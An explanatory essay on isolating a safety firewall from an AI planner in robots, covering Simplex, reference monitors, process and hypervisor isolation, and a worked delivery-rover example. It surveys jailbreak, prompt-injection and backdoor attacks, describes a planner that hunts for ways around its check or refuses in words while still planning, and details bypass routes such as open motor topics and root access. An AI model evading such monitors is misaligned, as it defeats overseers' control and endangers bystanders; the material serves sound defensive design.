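# Isolating a safety firewall from an AI planner: processes, hypervisors, microcontrollers and the signed command interface

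## What is being separated from what, and against whom?

A safety firewall is a small, trusted component that sits between an AI system and a machine's moving parts and checks every command before the machine carries it out. The AI system, called the planner, decides what a robot, vehicle or other machine should do next and proposes the commands. Many planners are now large neural networks, including language models like those behind chatbots, and nobody can verify such a network the way engineers verify a brake controller. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, therefore advise designers not to make the model the trusted core of a vehicle or robot. They recommend drawing explicit boundaries around the model and using formal proof on parts simple enough to prove.

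The idea of separating safety systems from control systems predates AI planners. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian nuclear regulation requires a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from the systems that run it, and other countries have similar rules.

Designers of AI-driven machines can separate the firewall from the planner in several ways. They can run the firewall on the planner's computer as its own process, a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. They can use a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into virtual machines with separate memory, processor time and devices. Or they can move the firewall to a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip with its own processor and memory. In each case, the planner should reach the firewall only through a command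 interface, a declared channel and message format for proposing commands.

### A rover, a firewall and a fallback

The example here is an invented delivery rover, with round figures, that carries parcels along pavements. Its planner takes in camera images and an errand in plain words, and proposes a speed and a turn rate 100 times a second. The rover must never drive faster than 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, so the firewall compares each proposed speed with that limit. It passes a proposal of 1.2 m/s to the actuators, the parts that act on the world (here the drive motors and the brake), and blocks a proposal of 4 m/s.

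Refusal alone does not make the rover safe. When a computer refuses to open a file, the file stays shut and that is the end of it. When the firewall refuses a command to a rover already under way, the rover is still under way, and something has to stop it. That is the job of the fallback controller, a simple controller that takes over when the planner's command is missing or the firewall has refused it. The rover's fallback controller brakes to a standstill. (Standing still is a luxury of slow ground vehicles; an aircraft's fallback has to keep flying.)

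Missing commands matter as much as wrong ones, because a planner's computer can crash or hang. A watchdog timer handles this by triggering a safe action when no fresh, valid command arrives in time. At full speed the rover travels 1.5 cm between commands, so a watchdog that waits for ten missing commands lets it travel 15 cm before braking begins.

### Why the check cannot live inside the planner

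Writing the limit into the planner's instructions would not guarantee that the speed stays within it, although it would be easier than building a separate firewall. With "never exceed 1.5 m/s" in its prompt, a language model will produce compliant output most of the time, but that output also depends on the errand, the conversation so far and any text in front of the camera.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots controlled by language models. Attackers have got past a model's training by placing a harmful request in a fictional scene. BadRobot, one attack framework in the survey, exposed a failure in which the model declines a request in words but still generates an executable plan for it. Even without an attacker, two ordinary phrasings of the same request ("pick up the red ball", "grab the red ball") can lead a robot to behave differently.

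Filtering the planner's text for harmful language does little better, because dangerous commands seldom contain any. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" is harmless in an open space but catastrophic at the edge of a cliff. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that text-based guardrails do not establish whether an action respects the limits of the hardware, the robot's motion or its surroundings.

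A programmer might instead put the limit in the planner's code, as a line that reduces any speed above 1.5 to 1.5. This check is worth keeping because it catches honest mistakes, but it cannot guarantee the limit because it can fail along with the planner. A fault that corrupts the program's memory can change the stored 1.5, an update that replaces the planner can drop the line, and an intruder who controls the program can alter the check. If the program hangs, the check stops running too, possibly with the last command still in force at the motors.

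### The Simplex pattern

Control engineers had this problem long before language models, and their best-known answer is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes it as a way to upgrade control and radar software while the system runs, even if the new software contains errors. The paper gives the example of a factory whose research department had found a better process. The line manager would not install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production.

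The usual protection against failure is to have several identical computers vote, but this does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them, and if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the faulty version outvotes the old one. Sha and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring redundant controllers to agree. Two controllers may produce quite different outputs, provided that each keeps the machine within its requirements.

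The resulting pattern has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but no one has fully verified, a simple controller that performs less well but engineers trust, and switching logic that lets the complex controller stay in control until its next command would endanger the machine. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. On the rover, the planner is the complex controller, the fallback controller is the simple one, and the firewall contains the switching logic.

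Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that she cannot verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that she can. She puts the two in separate virtual machines. The fast program can rearrange the items only through a small verified component, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any of them. A quick pass then checks whether the list is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The system therefore sorts correctly whatever the fast program does, and would do so even if a person took that program's place.

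Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. It has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which have been used for more than 25 years. The sophisticated controller flies the plane, but it should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could keep the plane stable.

Often nobody can say whether a given steering command is correct, whereas anyone can check that a list is sorted. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, Simplex passes the command, even if it is a bad one.

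*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the wider family of methods that includes Simplex, expresses this mathematically using two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment. The safe set is a smaller set inside it that a machine never leaves once it starts there, given the controller in charge and the limits of the machine's actuators.

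Give the rover a second rule, that it must not hit a wall, and the difference becomes plain. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the deceleration that the brake can deliver. The constraint set is d > 0, since the rover has not hit anything yet. The safe set under full braking is roughly

d > v² / (2a)

because v²/(2a) is the stopping distance. With v = 1.5 m/s and an assumed a of 1 m/s², that comes to about 1.13 m, plus 1.5 cm for each command period that passes before the brake acts. A rover half a metre from the wall at full speed breaks no rule, and no command can save it. The firewall has to switch at the boundary of the safe set, while the fallback controller can still succeed.

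The wall rule also depends on more components than the speed rule. The firewall needs only the command to compare a proposed speed with 1.5. To check the stopping distance for the wall rule, it also needs a reliable distance reading, so the sensor must not fail either.

Hobbs and colleagues open with a case in which the untrusted controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student passed out in a turn of nearly nine g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system on the aircraft predicted an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system did not depend on how the pilot's mind worked. The same independence makes this design attractive for neural networks, since engineers can replace the planner without verifying the firewall again. Hobbs and colleagues add that designers who use run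 time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. A delivery rover whose fallback controller brakes every few metres may be safe, but it will make few deliveries.

Sha lists three conditions for this to work. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one or the switching software, the simple component must run on time, and it must do its job despite every fault the designers have allowed for. Simplex was developed to handle faults from bad upgrades, and the first condition is much harder to meet when an attacker controls the complex component. The useful literature for that case is on computer security.

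### Three conditions, and the one that designers forget

Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. His panel worried about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control from within. They proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every use of a program, file or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson sets three conditions for it.

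1. It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the check, its verdicts are worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. No request may take effect without passing through it.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody knows whether the first two conditions hold.

He then measured a commercial system of the day against them, the HIS 635 mainframe with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which made it a reference monitor of sorts. But programs had to call GCOS for input and output, and most of GCOS ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS itself counted as the check, then the check was between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions long, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

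The second condition is called complete mediation in later literature. For the rover, it means that no command reaches an actuator without passing the firewall's check. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called it the primary underpinning of a protection system and stressed that it covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They also warned against reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because circumstances may have changed.

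Suppose the rover's builders have done everything else right. The firewall runs on its own chip in a sealed box. It is a few hundred lines long, and mathematicians have proved that it never passes a speed above 1.5 m/s. It sends approved commands over the motor bus, the shared wiring through which the motor controllers receive instructions. The planner's computer is on the same bus because an engineer wanted it to read the wheel speeds. If that connection also allows writing, the planner can send a 4 m/s command straight to the motors. Nobody has tampered with the firewall and the proof still holds, but isolating the firewall doesn't protect pedestrians from commands that never pass through it.

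Anderson argues that any program the check does not apply to is itself part of the security apparatus, so it must meet the other two conditions of being tamper-proof and small enough to analyse completely. A planner that can write to the motor bus is therefore part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the safety guarantee. A large neural network meets neither condition. The problem can be fixed by connecting the motors only to the firewall and having the firewall pass the wheel speeds back to the planner.

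Times when the firewall fails to protect the rover are harder to spot than wiring that bypasses it. The motors may have power for two seconds before the firewall finishes starting. A service mode may let a technician's laptop drive the wheels directly. The firewall may approve 1.5 m/s on a clear pavement and still apply that approval when the rover is beside a wall. Each of these gaps is part of the rover's attack surface, which is every point at which an attacker can send input to the trusted computing base or otherwise influence it.

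Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's rules apply to a firewall almost unchanged. The first is to keep the mechanism small, because people have to check its design line by line to find mistakes that open unwanted paths. Normal use doesn't reveal these mistakes, since normal users don't try those paths. The second rule is to refuse everything that isn't explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permitted commands usually shows up at once, when the firewall refuses something legitimate, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden commands lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing until an accident.

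### Rushby's criterion

The three conditions describe a good check but leave open how well it must be separated from the planner when both run on the same computer. Rushby (1981) gave the standard answer in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*: no part of the shared system should be able to distinguish it from an arrangement in which each part has its own machine and a few known cables join the machines. In his words, "it must appear as if each regime is a separate, isolated machine" (a regime is one of the separated parts), and information may flow only along the known cables. He called the small kernel that creates this illusion a separation kernel. Its one task is to ensure that the partitions communicate only over declared channels.

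Rushby's example, which is similar to the rover, is a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it enters a public network. One component faces the computer and handles readable data, another faces the network, and the encryption unit sits between them. The two components need to exchange some routing information unencrypted, so a second line bypasses the encryption unit. The software on the computer's side is too large and complex to verify, and it might send readable data down the bypass. Rushby therefore puts a small "censor" on that line, which lets through only traffic with the form of legitimate routing messages. Apart from the encryption hardware, the censor is then the only component that performs a security task, and the separation between components provides the rest of the protection. The censor corresponds to a safety firewall, with the planner in place of the unverifiable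 software and the command interface in place of the bypass.

Proving that two components have no undeclared channel between them is difficult when they also have declared ones. Rushby's method removes the declared channels for the proof. In software, a channel is always a shared object, a piece of memory that one side writes and the other reads, so replacing it with a private copy for each side removes the channel. If one can then show that the two sides are completely isolated, the declared channels were the only connections between them.

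For isolation itself he states six conditions. Two concern the processor. Write s for the complete state of the shared computer, P(s) for the part of that state that the planner's side can perceive, and F(s) for the firewall's part. Suppose the computer performs an operation c on the planner's behalf. Then

P(c(s)) = c′(P(s)) and F(c(s)) = F(s),

where c′ is an operation on the planner's imaginary private machine. The left-hand equation requires that the planner's side gets exactly what a machine of its own would have given it. The right-hand one requires that nothing changes for the firewall. The remaining four conditions extend the idea to input and output devices, so that, for instance, activity by the planner's camera cannot alter the firewall's state. (Researchers have since completed proofs of this general kind for a working kernel, seL4.)

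Rushby's criterion requires that no information leak, but a rover also needs what Sha requires, that the simple component run on time. Rushby illustrates his approach with a British kernel of about 5,000 machine words in which each partition ran until it gave up the processor voluntarily. He accepted that one partition could starve the others, because on a single-purpose communications device this affected reliability but did not leak secrets. On a moving machine, starvation is a safety problem. If the planner holds the processor for a second, it discloses and corrupts nothing, but the firewall does not run and the rover covers a metre and a half unsupervised.

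### Four kinds of adversary

How strong the wall must be depends on what is pushing against it, and four cases are worth keeping apart.

The mildest threat is a faulty planner. A bug might shift a decimal point so that the planner proposes 15 m/s, or the planner might misclassify a shop window as open road or stop sending commands. These errors are accidental and not aimed at the firewall. Simplex was designed for this case, and the check, the watchdog and the fallback controller handle most of these faults if they survive a planner crash.

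The next case is a planner that an attacker manipulates through its inputs. Huang and colleagues sort such attacks into jailbreaks, which get the model to act against its training; prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material the model reads; and backdoors, where an attacker has tampered with the model's training so that an innocent-looking phrase or object triggers a harmful plan. The planner's program still runs as its makers wrote it, and the attacker can do only what the planner could already do. If the planner can only propose a speed and a turn rate, the firewall rejects 4 m/s just as it would from a faulty planner. But the attacker can choose the most harmful command that the firewall allows, and a firewall that checks only speeds cannot distinguish a theft from a delivery.

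An outsider with root access, which is full administrative control of the operating system on the planner's computer, doesn't need to persuade the planner of anything. This attacker can replace the planner, read every secret key stored on the machine, send any message through any device connected to it, and change the operating system's rules about which programs can access what. Huang and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know, from a stranger who can only talk to the robot to an insider with the model's weights. For the firewall, what an attacker can access matters more than what they know. The middle category in the scheme is an attacker who knows which model the robot uses but has no access to its motor controllers or hardware safety filters. The designer has to build the system so that even an attacker with root access to the planner's computer cannot access those controllers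 or filters.

The fourth adversary is a planner that looks for a way around the check. It doesn't need to break in, because it already runs on the machine and can send the firewall 100 messages a second for as long as the rover is switched on. It can try many routes, remember which ones worked, and read any manual or source code it can reach. A planner could behave this way without malice, and without anyone intending it, if it learned in training that parcels arrive sooner when a command gets past the speed check. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had reached computer systems outside their test environments.

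Anderson's malicious user, who has a legitimate account and can run programs, is a fair description of such a planner. A designer has to assume that the planner may also obtain root access and will learn the firewall's whole design. Saltzer and Schroeder advised basing protection on specific keys, which are easy to guard, and never on an attacker's ignorance of how the mechanism works.

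## How far does a process boundary protect the firewall?

The cheapest way to separate the firewall from the planner is to run them as two processes on one computer. This needs no extra hardware, and every mainstream operating system supports it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has full control of the hardware and protects the firewall by keeping the two processes apart.

### What the kernel enforces

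Each process has its own address space, a private set of memory addresses. The processor translates these into physical locations using tables that only the kernel can change. The planner's tables don't include the location where the firewall stores its limit of 1.5 m/s, so a planner bug that writes to the wrong address can corrupt the planner's own data but cannot change the limit.

A process confined in this way can compute on its own, but it needs a system call, which is a request to the kernel, for most other operations, such as opening a file, sending a message or writing to the motor port. The kernel checks each request before acting on it, which makes it a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

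Much of that checking depends on user accounts. Every process runs under an account, and on Linux and similar systems a hardware device appears as a file with an owner. The rover's builders create one account for the planner and another for the firewall, and give only the firewall's account access to the motor port. If the planner tries to open the port, the kernel returns an error. Separate accounts also protect the firewall process. The kernel generally lets a process stop or debug others under the same account, and a debugger can rewrite the memory of the program it examines. If an engineer runs both programs under her own account, they have separate address spaces, but the planner can open the motor port and can generally stop or alter the firewall.

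A system-call filter further limits the kernel code that the planner can reach. Linux has several hundred system calls, and each one leads into kernel code that a hostile program can probe with odd arguments. The filter lists the calls the planner may make and is fixed before the planner starts. The planner has to read camera frames and send proposals, but it never has to load a driver or mount a disk, so the filter can block the calls that do those things.

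That leaves the command interface. The firewall creates a pair of connected sockets, the two ends of a private line inside the computer, and gives one end to the planner when it starts the planner's process. Other programs can't connect to the line because it has no name or port number. If the builders have closed every other channel, this line is the known cable in Rushby's picture. The firewall still has to parse what arrives on it, and a flaw in the parsing code would give the planner a way into the firewall.

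On Unix-like systems, a new process inherits the files, sockets and devices its parent has open, which is how the planner gets its socket. If the firewall opens the motor port before starting the planner, the planner can inherit the port too and write to it directly, because the kernel checks permission when a process opens a device, not at each write. The firewall should therefore start the planner before opening the port, or mark the port so that new processes do not inherit it.

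### A small monitor and an exposed worker

Programmers have long used this arrangement outside robotics. The best-known case is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network. Originally, the process that handled each connection kept root access throughout, so one mistake in about 44,000 lines of code could give a stranger control of the machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split that process in two. An exposed worker handles network traffic under an otherwise unused account, and it can access only an empty directory until the user has logged in. To perform a privileged operation, the worker sends a request over a socket pair to a monitor, which validates the request and carries it out.

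The monitor accepts a short list of requests that changes with the stage of the login. At the start, the worker may make only two requests, each once. The worker can request a signature made with the server's private key, but no request returns the key itself. A rover's planner should likewise be able to propose a speed but never obtain the motor port.

Parts of the OpenSSH design are unsuitable for a moving machine. After login, the OpenSSH monitor opens a terminal for the user and passes the open handle to the worker, which then uses it without further checks. A firewall that handed over the motor port like this would check one request and none of the commands that followed. The OpenSSH monitor also shuts down when it receives an invalid request, which ends the attacker's connection. The rover's firewall has to keep running instead, drop the message and hand control to the fallback controller.

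The split left 67.7% of the code, counting libraries, running without privilege. Assuming bugs are spread evenly through the code, Provos and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra privilege. Their check against known bugs is more persuasive. The split would have contained an arithmetic error in packet handling, an off-by-one error that logged-in users could exploit, and a flaw in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It also confined bugs that were discovered only after it was built. It slowed an uncompressed login only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds.

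The remaining third still runs with privilege. It has 8,391 lines, including authentication code and libraries, and only about 900 of them belong to the monitor. Builders of a firewall should also count all the privileged code, since a few hundred lines of checks can bring in thousands of lines of library code.

In 2024 the security company Qualys found a serious flaw on OpenSSH's privileged side. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 traces it to a timing error in code that runs with full privileges outside any sandbox. An attacker without an account could use it to run programs as root on many Linux systems. According to CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability Affecting OpenSSH* (2024), it affected versions from 8.5p1 up to 9.8p1 and some much older ones.

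### The same split for an AI agent

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies privilege separation to AI agents that read files, run commands and send messages on someone's computer. The language model runs in an agent process that has no file access and can connect only to the model's provider and a second process, the engine. The engine validates each proposed action and carries out those that pass. Because the link between the two processes uses a network port rather than a private socket pair, the engine requires a random 128-bit token before it accepts a connection.

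At every launch, the agent process tries to write a file, read a known file, connect to an unauthorised address and reach the engine process through the operating system's process directory. Its sandbox should block all four attempts, and if any succeeds, the system does not start. The rover's builders could easily add a similar check. At each boot, the planner's process would try to open the motor port before loading the neural network, and the rover would stay parked if the port opened.

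The engine's validator has four tiers. The first uses fixed rules to decide clear cases. The second uses 37 hand-written patterns and a small trained classifier, either of which can block an action. The third uses a separate language model to judge doubtful cases from the proposed action alone, without the conversation. The fourth is a human, and the engine refuses the action if nobody answers within 300 seconds. An error in any tier also blocks the action.

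Fokou first tried harmful requests on three language models, and all three refused every one, with or without the validator. To test the validator itself, Fokou then injected 280 harmful tool calls, in nine categories, directly into the validation code, simulating a planner that an attacker already controls. The default configuration blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest configuration blocked all 280, along with 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. The three calls that got through by default were a deletion of a temporary file, a web request to a plausible address and a command that lists environment variables. The language-model tier had classified all three as harmless.

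These are good results for a validator, but they somewhat overstate its performance. Earlier testing had exposed gaps in the rules, and Fokou added deny rules and 17 patterns before reaching the published figures, so the score partly reflects attacks that the rules had been adjusted to catch.

The injected calls provide almost no evidence about the process boundary, because they started at the validator and never had to escape the agent process. Fokou also assumes that the adversary cannot run code on the host outside the agent system, and treats compromise of the operating system as out of scope. The evaluation therefore includes no hostile program in the agent process that attacks the kernel or tries to alter the engine's memory. The launch probes do test the boundary, but they check whether the sandbox is badly configured, not whether a determined attacker could break it.

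Delay would also limit the use of such a validator on a robot. The fixed rules take under a millisecond, but the tier with the classifier takes a median of 1.9 seconds. The rover would travel almost three metres in that time, but its watchdog would brake it long before the check finished. Fokou expects a better implementation to bring the delay below 50 milliseconds, but 50 milliseconds is still five of the rover's command periods. Fokou leaves robots to future work and notes that many need responses within 10 milliseconds.

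### Limits that survive the checking process

Fokou acknowledges that if an attacker compromises the engine process, the whole security model fails. A robot can have another layer behind that process. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robots, simulators and games in which the planner and the runtime that executes its plans are separate processes that exchange text files. The planner may not issue raw hardware commands. Instead, it writes a "session" that states the goal, the skill to use, the target machine and the conditions for success, and a supervisor in the runtime checks it.

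Liu and colleagues separate planning from execution mainly for engineering reasons. Developers can trace a failure to one or the other, and one planner can drive many kinds of robot. How well a file-based interface resists an attacker depends on the file permissions. PhyAgentOS keeps machine-specific safety limits in a separate configuration file, so a builder who copies the design has to let the planner's account write sessions but not limits.

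The design has five safety layers. Before a session starts, the supervisor checks that the skill, the target and the permissions are compatible. Conversion code then translates actions into the machine's own units and coordinates, and the SafetyGuard component rejects or bounds commands with impossible values or excessive speeds. Heartbeat monitoring ends the session if a process stops responding. The last layer is the machine's native safeguards, such as torque limits, collision detection, watchdogs in the motor controllers and a hardware emergency stop. Liu and colleagues call these "the innermost and most authoritative layer", and they stay active when the software above them fails.

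On the rover, this layer could be a maximum speed stored in the motor controllers. It would still apply if an attacker took over the firewall process, as long as nobody could change it from the main computer. But manufacturers set such limits to suit the motor rather than the rover's use on pavement. The built-in maximum might be 4 m/s, since the same motors might also drive a faster cart, and a motor controller has no data on the distance to the wall. Native safeguards can limit the damage when the firewall fails, but they cannot apply its rules.

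### Root access defeats the firewall

A process boundary protects the firewall only if the kernel is secure. Provos and colleagues assume that the system-call interface is secure, but acknowledge in a footnote that this is not always true, citing a bug in an OpenBSD system call that let attackers run code in the kernel. Such code can rewrite the page tables that separate the planner's address space from the firewall's. The Linux source code has tens of millions of lines, far more than the mainframe system that Anderson's panel judged too large to analyse. A rover loads only part of it, but all the kernel code it loads is part of the trusted computing base.

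An attacker with root access can defeat the firewall without a kernel bug, by opening the motor port despite the file permissions, changing the speed limit in the firewall's memory, or replacing the firewall with a program that approves everything. The attacker could also gain that access through a program other than the planner or the firewall. For example, the rover's builders may well run OpenSSH so that technicians can service the fleet remotely. With a version that contained the 2024 flaw, a stranger who could reach the login service might have gained root on the rover, however carefully the builders had written the firewall. Every program that runs as root on that computer is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

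The planner is also harder to confine than OpenSSH's worker, which needs very little from the kernel. A neural planner needs a camera and usually a graphics processor, and much of the driver code for both runs inside the kernel. The system-call filter has to allow the calls that reach that code.

Even with every permission intact, the planner can interfere with the firewall by using up resources they share. It might start hundreds of processes or fill the memory, through a bug or on purpose. Provos and colleagues treat starvation as largely outside their scope but suggest limits on processes and processor time. The rover's builders should cap the planner's memory too, because Linux can kill a process when memory runs out, and that process may be the firewall. They should also give the firewall a higher scheduling priority than the planner. A watchdog inside the firewall process stops when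 that process does, so the timer that stops the motors should run outside it.

### The open motor topic

A firewall can also be useless even when the kernel works correctly. Many robot builders use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which is middleware that carries messages between programs running on an ordinary operating system. A program publishes messages under a named topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives them. *Privadome* (2022), a paper on delivery drones, points out that ROS 2 by itself does not authenticate senders and that any application can publish or subscribe to any topic.

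Suppose the rover's builders use ROS 2 throughout. The planner publishes to a topic called "proposed speed". The firewall checks each proposal and publishes the ones it approves to "motor speed". A driver program subscribes to "motor speed" and turns the wheels. Only the driver's account can open the motor port, and each of the three programs has its own address space.

The planner can still publish 4 m/s to "motor speed". The driver cannot distinguish this message from one the firewall sent, so it writes the command to the port. The kernel has enforced every rule it was given, but the planner has used the driver to reach a port it could not use itself. Complete mediation fails, just as it did with the shared motor bus.

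An engineer could cause this accidentally by installing a new planning package whose default output topic is "motor speed". The rover would drive normally in testing, perhaps a little more smoothly than before, because nothing would be blocking the planner's commands.

Open topics also expose the firewall's inputs. *Privadome* gives the example of a malicious program that publishes a video feed on the same topic as the genuine one. If the rover's firewall reads the distance to the wall from an open topic, another program can publish a false reading of ten metres, and the firewall will approve a speed that leaves no room to stop.

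ROS 2's remedy is SROS 2, a set of tools that lets builders specify which programs may use which topics and can also authenticate participants. But *About Security*, part of the ROS 2 documentation, explains that these features are off by default and stay off, even when the security files are in place, until someone sets an environment variable.

Switching on ROS 2's security features is not enough if the permissions are too broad. White and Arguedas (2020), in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves*, explain that processes get their security files from an enclave, which can cover a single process, a user account or a whole robot. If one enclave covers the whole rover, the planner has the same permission as the firewall to publish to "motor speed".

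The protection SROS 2 provides also depends on the operating system. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, note that the security standard behind SROS 2 assumes a secure operating system. They bypassed its protection by running a process that spied on the encryption library and by tampering with a configuration file. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a 2025 demonstration in which a doctored copy of the SROS 2 tools leaked the security credentials while a builder was creating them.

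Having no motor topic is simpler. The rover's firewall can include the driver code, open the motor port itself and take proposals only through the planner's private socket. ROS 2 can still carry maps and camera images. This makes the firewall process larger, but the driver was already part of the trusted computing base because a fault in it could turn the wheels too fast.

### Which adversaries a process boundary stops

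A process boundary is enough for a planner that is merely faulty, because the firewall keeps running when the planner crashes. The builders still have to block the planner from publishing to the motor topic and guarantee the firewall the processor time it needs.

The process boundary is also enough for a planner that an attacker manipulates through its inputs, as long as the planner's output can only become a speed and a turn rate. But many AI agents can also write and run programs. If the rover's planner can do this, instructions hidden on a poster in front of its camera could get it to run a hostile program under its own account. That program can then look for a kernel flaw without any further help from the planner.

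A process boundary offers no protection against an outsider with root access, and stricter settings on the same kernel will not change that. A planner that searches for a way around the check is the hardest case to judge. Separate accounts and a good system-call filter remove the easy routes, and the planner may never find another, but it needs only one flaw in the kernel or in any program that runs as root. Builders who take this possibility seriously should put the firewall somewhere root on the planner's operating system cannot reach.

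## How does a hypervisor or separation kernel isolate the firewall?

An attacker with root access controls everything that the planner's operating system controls, so only something underneath that operating system can still protect the firewall. A type-1 hypervisor runs there, directly on the hardware. On the rover, Linux and the planner would run in one virtual machine and the firewall in another, both on the same chip.

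Modern processors reserve a privilege level for the hypervisor, above the one an operating system's kernel uses. An attacker with root access in the planner's virtual machine therefore has full control of Linux there but cannot control the firewall's virtual machine. This holds only if the hypervisor has no exploitable flaw and the rover's builders have divided the hardware correctly.

### Dividing memory, cores and devices

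The page tables that keep processes apart belong to the kernel, and an attacker with root can rewrite them. A hypervisor adds another set of tables that only it can change. The guest's kernel (a guest is the operating system inside a virtual machine) translates a program's address into what it treats as a physical address. The processor then translates that result again, using the hypervisor's tables. This is second-stage address translation. With G for the guest's translation and H for the hypervisor's,

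physical address = H(G(program's address)).

An attacker with root can replace G with anything, but the processor still applies H to G's output. If the planner's H never produces an address in the firewall's memory, the attacker cannot reach the stored limit of 1.5 m/s by changing G. Accessing an address missing from H causes a fault, which passes control to the hypervisor.

A hypervisor can divide processor time just as strictly. It may let virtual machines take turns on a core, as an operating system does with processes, but it can also permanently assign each machine its own cores. If the rover's chip has four cores and one is reserved for the firewall, a planner that starts hundreds of processes can fill only the other three. The firewall's core then sits idle most of the time. The cores still compete for shared caches and memory bandwidth, so a busy planner can slow the firewall down.

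A hypervisor can isolate most devices the same way it isolates memory. Software operates these devices through registers at fixed memory addresses, so the hypervisor can assign a device to one virtual machine by mapping the device's registers only in that machine's page tables.

The firewall's virtual machine must be the only one with access to the motor bus controller. If builders left the controller with the planner, or shared it, because Linux already has the driver, an attacker with root in Linux could write to the motors directly, and complete mediation would fail however good the hypervisor is. The firewall's machine should also control the distance sensor, so that the planner can't falsify its readings.

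The circuit board can prevent this. If the camera and the motor interface share one USB controller, a hypervisor that assigns whole controllers has to give both devices to the same virtual machine. To separate them, the builders need a board with a second controller.

### Devices that write to memory by themselves

Second-stage translation applies only to memory accesses by the processor. Many devices also read and write memory on their own, through direct memory access (DMA). The rover's camera interface might place each frame in memory without the processor copying it. The driver in the planner's Linux tells the device where to write, so an attacker with root could give it an address inside the firewall's memory, and the device would overwrite the speed limit with pixels.

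An IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) closes this route. It sits between devices and memory and translates every address a device uses, following tables that the hypervisor controls. The hypervisor gives the camera the same view of memory as the planner's machine, so a misdirected frame can overwrite only that machine's memory. On Arm chips, the IOMMU is usually called a System MMU, or SMMU. The hypervisor has to set it up before the planner's machine starts, and every DMA-capable device that the planner controls has to sit behind it.

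### One-way buffers

The two machines still have to communicate, so the hypervisor can map small regions of memory into both. The planner's machine may write to the proposal buffer, and the firewall's machine may only read it. Another buffer carries wheel speeds and distances from the firewall's machine to the planner's, which can read them but not alter them. These buffers correspond to the known cables in Rushby's criterion, and the hypervisor's configuration lists every one.

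Shared memory still needs care. The planner can change a proposal while the firewall is checking it, for example by replacing 1.2 with 4 after the comparison. The firewall should therefore copy the proposal into its own memory, check the copy and pass on only the copy. Keeping only the newest proposal in the buffer also helps, because a planner that writes 10,000 proposals a second then overwrites its own messages, and the firewall still reads one per period.

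### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two implementations of this design. Both use CLARE, a type-1 hypervisor for systems with strict deadlines, on AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chips. A "rich" virtual machine runs Linux and the neural network, which the researchers treat as untrustworthy by definition. A "safe" virtual machine handles sensing, monitoring and actuation, and contains a simple backup controller. Three of the seven authors list an affiliation with Accelerat, the company that develops CLARE.

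The simpler machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole hinged at the arm's end has to stay upright. Linux gets three processor cores and 2 GB of memory, while the safe side gets one core, 256 MB and a small real-time operating system called Erika3. Linux cannot directly access any device in the control loop. The safe side measures the angles, sends them to the network through one port and reads the proposed motor voltage from another.

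Every 2 ms a monitor task on the safe side decides which controller should be in charge. The state x consists of two angles and two angular speeds, and the monitor computes a single number from it,

xᵀPx,

where P is a fixed 4×4 matrix. Nesti and colleagues chose P so that the states with xᵀPx < 1 form an ellipsoid from which the backup controller should always be able to bring the pole upright. This ellipsoid serves as the safe set. When the state leaves it, the monitor switches to the backup controller, and it lets the network back in only once the number has fallen below 0.1. The wide gap stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

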